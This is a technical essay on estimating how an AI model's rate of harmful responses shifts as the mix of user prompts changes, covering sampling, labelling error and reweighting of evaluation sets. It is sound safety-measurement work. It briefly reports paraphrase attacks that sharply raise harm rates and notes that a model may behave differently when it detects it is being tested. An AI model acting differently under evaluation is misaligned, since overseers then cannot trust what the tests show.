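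Leonelli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, proportional covariation keeps the new distribution as close as possible to the old one, as measured by KL divergence and a family of related measures. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls it the gold standard. This makes it a sensible default, but the result is about distributions and doesn't show how users behave. If a developer expects a particular group of users to leave, the evaluator should include that change in the score. For traffic moving from category j to category k, the score is 1/w_k for prompts in k, −1/w_j for prompts in j, and zero for the rest.

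### What else moves with a feature

Features are correlated, so changing how common one is may change how common others are. *compar:IA* (2026) describes over 175,000 conversations on a French government platform, where users mostly asked about health to get advice and about science to learn something. Suppose that 10% of prompts are about health, 80% of those are requests for advice, and 30% of all prompts are requests for advice. Suppose also that the harm rate depends only on the topic and is 100 per 100,000 for health and 20 per 100,000 for everything else. R is then 28 per 100,000.

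An evaluator who wants to know what happens if advice-seeking rises to 40% can model the change in two ways. The first makes advice-seeking prompts more common and keeps everything else about them the same, which raises health prompts to 12.4% of traffic and R to 29.9. The second conditions on topic, so that people seek advice more often within each topic. Health prompts then stay at 10% and R at 28. At the assumed mix, the derivative of R is 4.0 per 100,000 in the first model and exactly zero in the second.

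The first model suits a developer who expects new customers resembling today's advice-seekers, while the second suits one who expects existing users to change how they ask. Thams and colleagues make the same point about hospitals. An analyst who shifts the testing rate given disease, while holding fixed the distribution of age given testing and disease, assumes that ordering more tests changes how old the patients are. The arithmetic still works, but no real change in testing policy would have that effect. The evaluator therefore needs some view of what causes what, which can't come from the graded responses.

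### Features that nobody labelled

If nobody labels a feature, the evaluator cannot compute its score or detect its effect on the harm rate. The evaluator also cannot detect the effect of a feature that never varies in the sample, because every prompt then has a score of zero, which makes the estimated derivative zero however dangerous the missing prompts are. Williams and colleagues, for instance, left out conversations with file attachments, so their sample cannot show how the harm rate depends on the share of conversations that have them.

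An unlabelled feature can also distort the derivative for a labelled one. Suppose people attempting misuse tend to persist after a refusal, which makes their conversations longer. If intent isn't labelled, the derivative for length will include some of the effect of intent. It will be correct only if the mix of intents at each length stays the same when the assumed distribution of lengths changes.

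In *Mandoline*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) illustrate how large such errors can be. They predicted the accuracy of language classifiers on a difficult test by reweighting examples from an easier one, to which they had added 1% of the difficult test. When they based the weights only on a label for whether the two sentences in an example shared words, the average error was 16.9%. Three more labels reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the output of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart reduced it to 0.6%. Training that classifier requires examples from the target population, which a developer may not have before release.

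Language models can help suggest features. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of texts using plain-language statements such as "is in English" or "is sports-related", each with a weight that makes matching texts more or less common. This is exponential tilting with yes-or-no features. The paper's algorithm proposes the statements, and a language model checks each one against each text. On encyclopedia entries with known topics, the algorithm recovered some topics almost perfectly, but its closest match for "artist" was "music", which matched the true label poorly. Such a tool widens the search for features, but it can only suggest ones that vary in the texts it gets.

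### Labelling errors

Language models usually assign the labels too, and their mistakes weaken the estimated link between a feature and harm. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of misuse attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts, and its errors are unrelated to harm. Because misuse attempts are so rare, 56% of the flagged prompts are false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, and their top priority is keeping false positives low.

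The effect of classification errors depends on which change in the prompt mix is being studied. For a shift in log-odds, random errors multiply the derivative by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.799, which reduces it from 20.0 to 16.0 per 100,000. False alarms have little effect on this derivative because a proportional increase in the flagged group adds harmless prompts along with the harmful ones. But the harm rate within the flagged group is only 8,900 per 100,000, compared with 20,000 for actual misuse. An evaluator who uses the flagged group's rate to predict the effect of moving 0.1% of traffic into misuse will underestimate that effect by more than half.

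Labelling errors can also attribute one category's harm to another. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) derives the bias in a regression on mislabelled categories and shows that it depends on the true effects of the categories that get mixed up. If the classifier labels a tenth of misuse attempts as dual-use, the derivative for dual-use prompts rises from 4.2 to 6.2, so this borderline category looks almost 50% more important than it is.

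Errors related to the outcome are harder to deal with. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), Farahat studied a language model that labelled job postings as remote or not. Nearly all the postings it flagged were remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones, and these paid more than the ones it caught. The estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low, and labelling more postings would not have reduced this bias.

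Misuse labels could easily have the same problem. Models tend to refuse requests that look dangerous, and classifiers tend to flag them. Suppose half of all misuse attempts are obvious and succeed 5% of the time, while the other half are disguised and succeed 35% of the time. If the classifier catches 90% of the obvious attempts and 50% of the disguised ones, the derivative falls from 20.0 to 11.0. If it missed the same overall share of attempts at random, the derivative would be 14.0.

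Noisy labels are sometimes good enough. Chen and colleagues used simple keyword rules instead of annotations to label which groups a comment mentioned, and their accuracy estimates were no worse. But they were estimating overall accuracy, which depends much less on a rare group than a harm rate does.

If errors are random and their rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them. In the example above, this means dividing the log-odds derivative by 0.799. Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, show how to correct regressions using the true category shares and the error probabilities, without relabelling any data. If errors are related to harm, people need to check a sample of prompts by hand. Farahat recommends that they read both flagged and unflagged records without seeing the outcome, since a reader who knows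 that a response was harmful may be quicker to call the request misuse. Unflagged prompts take the most work to check because so few are misuse attempts, only about 30 of every 100,000 in the example with disguised requests.

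## How many graded responses does the gradient need when harm is rare?

Even if every label and assumed share is correct, the gradient has a random error because the evaluator grades only a limited number of responses. Its size depends almost entirely on how many of those responses are harmful. In the four-category example, 100,000 randomly sampled prompts produce about 31 harmful responses.

### The variance for a yes-or-no grade

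The estimator is the average of y·s over n prompts, where y is the grade and s the score. The variance of such an average is the variance of a single term divided by n:

variance = (1/n) · [average of y²·s² − (dR/dθ)²].

A yes-or-no grade is 0 or 1, so y² equals y. The average of y·s² is then R times the average squared score among harmful cases, written m₂ here. The subtracted term is proportional to R², which is negligible when harm is rare. This leaves

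standard error ≈ √(R · m₂ / n).

A harmless response adds zero to the gradient estimate and almost nothing to its variance, whatever the prompt. An evaluator can therefore approximate the standard error from the harmful responses alone, by adding up their squared scores, taking the square root and dividing by n, the total number of graded responses.

When a category is rare, its prompts have scores near 1 and all others have scores near 0, so the gradient is roughly the number of harmful cases in the category divided by n. Its error is roughly the square root of that number, also divided by n. Misuse attempts produce 20 expected cases, which gives a gradient of about 20/n with an error of about 4.5/n.

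| Prompt category | Expected harmful cases in 100,000 prompts | Gradient ± one standard error, per 100,000 | Prompts needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.85 | −25.6 ± 5.0 | 380,000 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 2.0 | 1.4 ± 1.4 | 10 million |
| Borderline dual-use | 4.5 | 4.2 ± 2.1 | 2.5 million |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 20.0 | 20.0 ± 4.5 | 500,000 |

The sample is large enough to show that more misuse attempts would raise the harm rate. It gives weak evidence about dual-use prompts and almost none about emotionally sensitive ones.

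Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, call the sensitivity of a failure probability "at least one level more difficult" to compute than the probability itself. In the example, how much harder the gradient is to estimate depends on the prompt category. The relative error is 18% for R, 22% for the misuse gradient and about 100% for the sensitive-prompt gradient.

Reusing one set of grades for every assumption also risks false positives. If an evaluator tests 40 assumptions on the same 31 harmful cases and none of the assumptions has any effect, about two will look significant at the usual threshold of two standard errors.

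### Categories with no observed harm

If a sample is expected to contain two harmful responses to emotionally sensitive prompts, about one sample in seven will contain none. Every harmful case in such a sample lies outside the category and has a score of −0.02. If the other categories produce their expected 29 cases, the estimated gradient is −0.59 per 100,000, while the true gradient is +1.4. Because the formula gives a standard error of only 0.11, the evaluator would wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that more emotionally sensitive prompts would slightly lower the harm rate.

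The standard error is wrong because it measures variation among the harmful cases in the sample, and none of them come from this category. The false reassurance is also harder to notice for smaller categories. For example, a category with 0.01% of traffic and a 10% harm rate produces an average of one harmful case per 100,000 prompts, so 37% of samples of that size will contain none. The estimated gradient will then be about −0.003, which looks negligible.

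Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. But if m prompts produce no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/m. For the 2,000 sensitive prompts in the sample, that is 150 per 100,000, so the gradient could be anywhere from −0.6 to +2.4. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the Wilson interval for direct samples, which also keeps a realistic width when the count is zero. They needed it because many of the extreme values they were studying never appeared in 4.2 million stories from a very small model.

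An evaluator should therefore report the number of harmful cases next to each gradient, and replace the estimate with an upper limit when that number is zero.

### Subtracting a baseline

An evaluator can also subtract a constant b from every grade without biasing the gradient. The obvious choice is b = R. In the example, this reduces the variance of the misuse gradient by only 0.06%, because subtracting R = 0.0003 hardly changes the grades.

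The best constant baseline is the average of y·s² divided by the average of s². For misuse attempts it is 0.20, nearly the same as the category's own harm rate, and it lowers the standard error from 4.5 to 4.0. It does this by removing the noise from whether the sample happens to contain, say, 90 misuse attempts or 110. The best constant reduces the variance by only 0.5% for dual-use prompts and 0.1% for sensitive prompts. Using a baseline requires no extra graded responses, but it can't make up for a lack of harmful cases in the sample.

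### Sampling each category separately

A better remedy is stratified sampling, which means choosing how many prompts to test from each category, estimating each harm rate r_k, and computing w_k(r_k − R) from those estimates and the known shares. With 25,000 prompts from each category, the total is still 100,000 graded responses, but about 5,150 of them are harmful instead of 31.

The last column of the table instead uses Neyman allocation, which minimises the error in R by giving each category a number of prompts proportional to its share times the standard deviation of its grades. The result is about 80,400 ordinary prompts, 7,400 sensitive prompts, 7,400 dual-use prompts and 4,700 misuse attempts.

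| Quantity, per 100,000 | True value | Error, random sample | Error, 25,000 per category | Error, Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, misuse attempts | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Gradient, dual-use | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Gradient, emotionally sensitive | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gradient, ordinary | −25.6 | 5.0 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Harm rate R | 31.35 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

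Testing equal numbers of prompts from each category reduces the error for misuse attempts by a factor of 18 but barely improves the estimate of R. The ordinary category accounts for 98% of the estimate's remaining variance, because its 25,000 prompts are expected to produce only 1.25 harmful responses and its large share of the mix magnifies the error. In 29% of such tests, the evaluator would see no harmful response to an ordinary prompt and would then usually estimate R at about 26.5.

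The best design thus depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once*, Beh and Morio (2026) estimate both a failure probability and its derivative for an engineering example. Sampling only failures, which is ideal for the probability, required 22% to 60% more evaluations than the best compromise design for estimating both. Sampling for the derivative alone was worse. It gave the probability estimate infinite variance because that design almost never draws failures with a score near zero. Similarly, a design built solely around the misuse parameter would neglect ordinary prompts, which account for 15% of all harm, because their score for that parameter is only −0.001.

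Published advice on allocation conflicts for the same reason. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) recommends keeping the natural proportions. In its two applications, stratification reduced the variance by 21–22%, and optimal allocation added little. The paper notes that the added benefit depends on how much the variances differ between groups. In the prompt example, the standard deviation of a grade is 0.4 for misuse attempts and 0.007 for ordinary prompts, so natural proportions would give R an error of 5.2, nearly twice that of Neyman allocation. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, recommends sampling equal numbers from each class when the rare class is weighted to count as much as the common one. For a class with 0.1% of the data, Singh's formula makes this 250 times as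 efficient as natural proportions, provided the two classes have equal variance before weighting.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing the harm rates that the test is supposed to measure. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the same obstacle in checking classifiers for errors, where the ideal design samples only the defective cases, which nobody can identify before labelling them. For derivatives, *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) notes that the formula for the ideal design contains the sensitivity that the design is meant to estimate. Beh and Morio's practical answer is a small pilot sample. However, if the pilot finds no harmful responses in a category, Neyman allocation would give that category no prompts, so every category needs a guaranteed minimum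 number of prompts.

Two practical conditions limit the gain. First, the prompts in each category must be a fair sample of what users send in that category. If misuse attempts are 0.1% of traffic, collecting 25,000 real ones means screening about 25 million prompts. Second, the shares must be accurate, because the gradient is proportional to w_k. If misuse attempts are really 0.12% of traffic, the misuse gradient is 24.0 instead of 20.0, an error 16 times the sampling error of 0.25. Estimating a share requires labelling prompts but not generating new responses. A million correctly labelled prompts would give the misuse share with a relative standard error of about 3%.

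### More precise estimates for each prompt

Part of the gradient's error comes from using a single grade in place of h(x), the prompt's probability of harm, and part from the choice of prompts. If the evaluator grades k responses to each of n prompts, the variance is

(1/n) · [variance of h·s + (average of s²·h·(1 − h)) / k].

Extra responses shrink only the last term. Suppose every misuse attempt in the random sample of 100,000 prompts has the same 20% chance of success. Knowing h(x) exactly would then reduce the error in the misuse gradient from 4.5 to 2.0. But if a fifth of the attempts always succeed and the rest always fail, one response is enough to determine h(x), and the error stays at 4.5.

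With direct sampling and a fixed number of gradings, grading one response to each of many prompts is always at least as good as grading several responses to each of fewer prompts, as long as more prompts are available. Grading several responses per prompt makes sense when prompts are scarce or when the evaluator wants to estimate the risk of one particular prompt.

For that second purpose, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over responses. They draw k responses from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often, then correct for the alteration:

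estimate of h(x) = (1/k) Σ yⱼ · [probability of response j under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered one].

The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every response the original can. An evaluator can use the estimate in place of a grade and multiply it by the prompt's score, and the resulting gradient estimate is also unbiased.

The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours. It could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 responses per prompt. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that yields one harmful response on average, so the comparison is a weak check on the rarest cases. The method also requires access to the model's weights,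 and the grader's mistakes affect its estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it on small, fixed sets of single-turn prompts with models that do not reason before answering, and they describe using a realistic distribution of user prompts as a valuable next step.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares Angell and colleagues' method with a new one that samples only from the original model. The new method repeatedly copies partial responses that seem to be heading towards harm, drops others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. With 1,024 samples per run on Llama-3.1-8B, the five-run average from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129% on three types of harm, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the new method.

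However, these harms had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they were not very rare. At such rates, five runs of direct sampling with the same budget would typically be off by 7% to 28%, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method to direct sampling. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 in a small story-writing model, the best version of the new method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling.

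Liu and colleagues also reused samples collected under a strict definition of toxicity for a looser one, as a developer might after revising its harm policy. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because the altered model had concentrated on the responses that met the strict definition. The error of most versions of the new method stayed within about 2%.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in narrower settings, estimating probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate, one estimate in twenty was typically wrong by a factor of 16 or more. They explain that long responses are difficult because the correction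 is a product of one ratio per word, so small mismatches between the two models multiply until a few responses dominate the average.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) extrapolates from model versions in which harm is common. The paper tests how well this method separates prompts that occasionally produce harm from prompts that never did in 100,000 tries. This helps in deciding which prompts to examine, but the extrapolated values of h(x) can be biased, and any gradient built from biased values will be biased too.

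### Finding the rare harmful prompts

None of these methods for sampling responses chooses the prompts. That limitation matters most for the ordinary category, which has 5 harmful responses per 100,000. If every ordinary prompt carries that small risk, better estimates of h(x) would remove most of the error in R. But if one ordinary prompt in 20,000 always gets a harmful response and the others never do, the evaluator has to find those prompts. Rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so harm is probably concentrated in relatively few prompts.

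In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of this problem. They built random prompts by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) independently, and estimated how often a particular token would be a small model's top choice for the next one. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which here means drawing more of the prompts likely to trigger the token and reweighting them, worked best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity was second, and direct sampling was last. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a technique from physics that approaches the rare event in stages.

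Applying this to real users is difficult because each prompt's weight depends on its exact probability. Wu and Hilton knew those probabilities because they designed the distribution, but nobody knows how likely a real user is to type a given sentence. They suggest drawing prompts from a separate text-generating model, but the result would then describe that model's prompts. Using category shares avoids the problem because the probabilities within each category cancel, but for the same reason it can't guide a search within a category.

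Engineers have more ways to reduce the variance of failure-probability gradients. Au and Cao list several, including subset simulation, which moves towards failure through a series of intermediate thresholds. For a bridge, one threshold could be 80% of the load that would make it collapse, but a yes-or-no grade has no intermediate values to use. Dorman and colleagues conclude that when the property of interest is almost always absent, researchers need a smoother substitute that correlates with it. For harm rates, this could be a grader's numerical score. A poor substitute would make the search less efficient, but the final estimate would still be unbiased if the evaluator applied the original yes-or-no definition and the correct weights.

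### Parameters that act on every turn

Some assumptions affect every message in a conversation, such as the probability that a user pushes back on the model's last answer. The probability of the whole prompt is then a product over messages, and its score is the sum of the messages' scores. Each message's score averages zero given the conversation so far, so the scores are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of the total score therefore grows linearly with the number of messages. Glynn derives this growth for simulations that run for many steps.

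Suppose users push back with probability 30% at each message, and θ is the log-odds of doing so. Each message's score is 0.7 if the user pushes back and −0.3 otherwise, with a variance of 0.21. If harm is unrelated to pushing back, the true gradient is zero. With R at 31.35 per 100,000, an estimate from 100,000 prompts with one such message each has a standard error of 2.6 per 100,000. With 20 messages each, the standard error rises to 11.5, because each prompt's score is now the sum of 20 message scores and has 20 times the variance. The evaluator would need 20 times as many prompts to bring it back to 2.6.

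Leaving out messages sent after the graded response avoids some needless noise, since they cannot have caused the harm. Glynn does the same for costs that build up step by step. A baseline barely helps, because almost all of the noise comes from the scores of the harmful cases. The growth does not occur if the parameter affects only the type of conversation or its opening message. (Reweighting to a distant value of θ is much worse, with a variance that generally grows exponentially in the number of steps.)

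### Severity scores

If y is a severity rating instead of a yes-or-no grade, the variance depends on the average of y²·s², so severe cases count disproportionately. With the same scores s, reaching a given relative error takes more harmful cases, by a factor of the average of y² divided by the square of the average of y, both over harmful cases. This factor is 1.18 for the harmful cases that Hu and colleagues rated from 1 to 3, so switching to severity on that scale requires 18% more harmful cases.

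An open-ended measure, such as money lost or people affected, can require far more graded responses. Suppose 99% of harmful cases have severity 1 and 1% have severity 1,000. The factor is then 83. A sample with 20 harmful misuse cases has an 82% chance of including no severe ones. If it includes none, the evaluator will estimate a misuse gradient of about 20 when the true value is about 220. The calculated standard error will still be only about 4.5, because it is based on a sample without any severe cases.

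Some distributions have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, so the standard error formula doesn't apply. If the probability of exceeding a severity v falls as v^(−1.5), the error in the average shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. Capping the severity scale makes the variance finite, but the cap then determines how much the worst cases count.

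## Can an evaluation set stand in for deployment traffic?

The calculations so far assume that the prompts are a fair sample of what users send, at least within each category. Before release, a developer may have only an evaluation set, and an outside evaluator rarely has anything else. The score-function estimator can be computed the same way on such a set, but it gives the gradient for a population of users who send that set's mix of prompts.

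### The gradient at the wrong mix

If the evaluation set contains equal numbers of prompts from the example's four categories, the measured harm rate is 5,151 per 100,000, compared with 31.35 per 100,000 in deployment. Few people would mistake the higher figure for the rate in ordinary use, but the errors in the gradients are easier to miss.

| Prompt category | Harm rate, per 100,000 | Gradient at equal shares | Gradient at deployment shares |
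|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | −1,287 | −25.6 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 100 | −1,263 | +1.4 |
| Borderline dual-use | 500 | −1,163 | +4.2 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 20,000 | +3,712 | +20.0 |

Two signs change because the average harm rate is much higher in the evaluation set than in deployment. Dual-use prompts are 16 times as harmful as the average deployment prompt but a tenth as harmful as the average evaluation prompt. Adding more of them to the evaluation set reduces the share of misuse attempts and lowers the measured rate. A developer who relied on the equal-shares column would expect growth in dual-use traffic to lower the harm rate, when in deployment it raises it.

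Proportional gradients have the same fault. For dual-use prompts, d log R/dθ is −0.23 at equal shares and +0.135 at deployment shares.

An evaluation set can give the wrong direction for how a change in the prompt mix would affect the harm rate in deployment. For example, OpenAI's published harassment figures for GPT-5.5 are 17.8% on difficult prompts and 0.056% on production-like traffic. Adding more conversations of a type in which the model fails 1% of the time would lower the first figure and raise the second.

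### Reweighting the gradient

Importance weights can correct the gradient as well as the harm rate. Let q(x) be the probability of prompt x in the evaluation set, and ω(x) = p_θ(x)/q(x) its importance weight. Multiplying and dividing each term of the gradient by q(x) gives

dR/dθ = Σ q(x) · ω(x) · h(x) · s(x),

which the evaluator can estimate from test prompts as

(1/n) Σ ω(xᵢ) · yᵢ · s(xᵢ).

If each prompt type has an equal share of the test set, the weights are 0.004 for misuse attempts and 0.036 for dual-use prompts. In a test of 100,000 prompts, the 5,000 expected harmful responses to misuse attempts count as 20 after weighting, and the 125 to dual-use prompts count as 4.5. The gradients are 20.0 and 4.2, which are the correct values.

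The score s(x) must also be computed from the deployment mix. For a dual-use prompt, the score for the dual-use log-weight is 1 − 0.009 rather than the test's 1 − 0.25. An evaluator who used the correct weights but kept the test's scores would get −3.3 for dual-use prompts, which still has the wrong sign.

Computing w_k(r_k − R) with harm rates from the evaluation set and shares from traffic statistics is a simpler way to get the same answer. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it for language models, after rewriting benchmark questions in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed, probably more often for hard questions, so the paper groups questions by difficulty and weights each group by its share of the original benchmark. Those shares were known exactly because the target was a benchmark rather than a population of users.

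*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a score weighted to a deployment distribution. The score combines a few trusted labels with easily obtained signals, such as another model's judgments, that are available for every test item. These signals reduce the noise in the estimate for each group of questions without biasing it, even if the signals themselves are biased. The experiments, on eight benchmarks, test only these group estimates and not the deployment-weighted score.

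Reweighting of this kind dates back at least to Shimodaira (2000). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) cites that work and warns that the method can be unstable in small samples. A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power below 1, which moves them all closer to 1, but this can badly distort the estimated harm rate. In the example, taking the square root of every weight and rescaling gives 558 per 100,000, about 18 times the true rate.

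Limiting the weights to a fixed range carries a similar risk. *CORA* (2026), a method for restraining AI agents that operate phone apps, weights each app by its share of recent use divided by its share of the calibration data, with a floor and a ceiling. In the prompt example, a floor of 0.1 would give a harm rate of 497 per 100,000. Most of the correction comes from giving misuse attempts a weight of 0.004, so any higher floor undoes part of it.

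### What the correction assumes

The reweighted gradient equals the deployment gradient if four conditions hold:

- **Overlap.** Every kind of prompt that users send could also have appeared in the evaluation set.
- **Equal risk within categories.** The test prompts in each category are, on average, as likely to cause harm as users' prompts in that category.
- **Known shares.** The evaluator knows how deployment traffic divides among the categories.
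- **The same grader.** The harm rates from the test use the definition of harm that the developer wants to apply in deployment.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) states general versions of the first two. If an evaluator could weight every exact prompt, equal risk would hold automatically, because h(x) is the same wherever x comes from. But nobody knows the probability of an exact prompt, and category weights correct only each category's share of the prompts.

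Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, so overlap often fails for ordinary prompts. In the example, the other three categories contribute 26.5 per 100,000 to R, so without testing ordinary prompts we know only that R is at least 26.5 per 100,000. We can still estimate the misuse gradient closely, because 0.001 × (20,000 − R) stays between 19.9 and 20.0 for any R up to 100. But we can't determine the sign of the gradient for emotionally sensitive prompts, because it is positive only if the harm rate on ordinary prompts is below about 76 per 100,000.

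A test made only of harmful requests would miss harmful responses to prompts that look safe. Of the 141 harmful responses that Hu and colleagues found, 32 were to prompts that annotators had rated safe. Those prompts were written for a test, so the proportion may be quite different in real use.

An evaluation set may also pass an overlap check only because the features are too coarse. Lin and colleagues compared competition mathematics problems with altered versions that required different reasoning. When they represented the text with simpler language models, the two sets overlapped almost perfectly under most of them. The difference was much larger with GPT-4.1. Similarly, an evaluation set and a log of user conversations can match perfectly on topic and language while differing in what makes a request dangerous.

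### Prompts selected because a model failed

Equal risk within categories is the condition evaluation sets are most likely to break, because their designers often want difficult prompts. Suppose the category shares and the other harm rates are correct, but the dual-use test prompts were picked for difficulty, so the model fails on 5,000 per 100,000 of them instead of 500.

| Quantity, per 100,000 | Representative dual-use prompts | Difficult dual-use prompts |
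|---|---|---|
| Harm rate R | 31.35 | 71.85 |
| Gradient, dual-use | 4.2 | 44.4 |
| Gradient, misuse attempts | 20.0 | 19.9 |

The estimated harm rate more than doubles, and dual-use prompts wrongly overtake misuse attempts as the category that matters most. The order reverses once selection multiplies the dual-use failure rate by about 4.5, much less than a tenfold error. Reweighting can't remove this bias, because it changes how much the dual-use category counts, not which prompts represent it.

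A tenfold error can arise quite innocently. Suppose a developer collects every dual-use prompt from past traffic to which the model gave a harmful response, then tests the same model on those prompts again. The chance that a prompt enters the test is proportional to p(x)·h(x), so the expected failure rate is

average of h(x)² ÷ average of h(x),

with both averages taken over dual-use traffic. If every dual-use prompt has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, the test rate is also 0.5% and selection does no damage. If a tenth of the prompts have a 5% chance and the rest have none, the average risk in traffic is still 0.5%, but the test rate is 5%. The inflation factor is 1 plus the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of h(x) and its mean. So the bias depends on how unevenly risk is spread within the category, which a single response per prompt does not reveal.

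Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each always fail on 0.5% of dual-use prompts and never on the others, and whether one fails on a prompt is unrelated to whether the other does. A test built from the old model's failures would show a 100% failure rate for the old model and 0.5% for the new one, although both would cause users the same amount of harm. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of adversarial prompts are expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied training data for Astra. Including them tests whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't make the set representative of what users send.

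### How much risk varies with wording

The paraphrase experiment by Angell and colleagues is the clearest evidence that risk varies within a category. They used xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, 7,725 prompts in all, and estimated the risk of each prompt with their importance-sampling method.

Rewriting a request changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For the request about xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewrite raised the probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. For a request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Llama's probability rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. When responses were sampled directly, the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful ones sooner, so the differences are not just noise in the estimation method.

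These examples are the worst of 25 rewrites, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording, but one risky wording can dominate an average. Phi-4's worst rewrite of the xenophobia request had a probability of 0.19. If users sent all 26 versions equally often, the harm rate for that request would be at least 0.7%, more than 7,000 times what a test of the original wording alone would suggest. If they never used the worst rewrite, the rate could be far lower. The experiment doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and nobody measured how often people use each one.

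Angell and colleagues also used risk estimates from 30% of the 7,725 prompts to forecast how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given level of risk, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the prompts at random, so both parts came from the same distribution, and rewrites of a single request could fall on both sides. A random split satisfies overlap and equal risk by construction, so the result supports the forecasting method but not the transfer from an evaluation set to real users.

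Finer categories would help if they separated safe wordings from risky ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that prompts under one label, such as "violent wrongdoing", fall into distinct groups, including operational planning and narrative role-play. An evaluator could make each group its own category, but would then need to know its share of traffic. Grok-3's paraphrases would be harder to separate, since most differ only by a few near-synonyms.

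### Shares, settings and graders

Traffic shares and test rates must also refer to the same categories. People who write a test usually know which prompts are misuse attempts, whereas the traffic share usually comes from a classifier. The earlier classifier, which catches 80% of misuse attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts, would give a misuse share of 0.18% when the true share is 0.1%. Multiplying 0.18% by the rate of 20,000 per 100,000 measured on genuine misuse attempts gives a contribution to R of 36 instead of 20. The evaluator could avoid this error by running the same classifier on the test prompts, but only if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as on traffic.

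Sometimes an evaluator knows the share of each feature but not of each combination. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), a paper on map-based predictions, handles this by choosing weights that make the test set match the known total for each feature. This is more stable than estimating the full ratio, but some uncertainty remains. Suppose 20% of traffic is not in English and 0.1% consists of misuse attempts, which succeed 15% of the time in English and 40% of the time in other languages. The attempts could add anywhere from 15 per 100,000 to R, if all are in English, to 40 per 100,000, if none are. Weights that match only the two totals take the link between language and misuse from the test set.

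The setting can change a model's responses even when the user's words are the same. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) ran 401 prompts from two benchmarks through both a chat interface and the programming interface (API) that most tests use. With web search off, the chat responses were less accurate than the API responses on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and made chat the more accurate interface on one benchmark. The study measured accuracy, so the effect on rates of harmful responses may differ in size. But a test without the deployed system's tools and instructions omits part of the prompt, and a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

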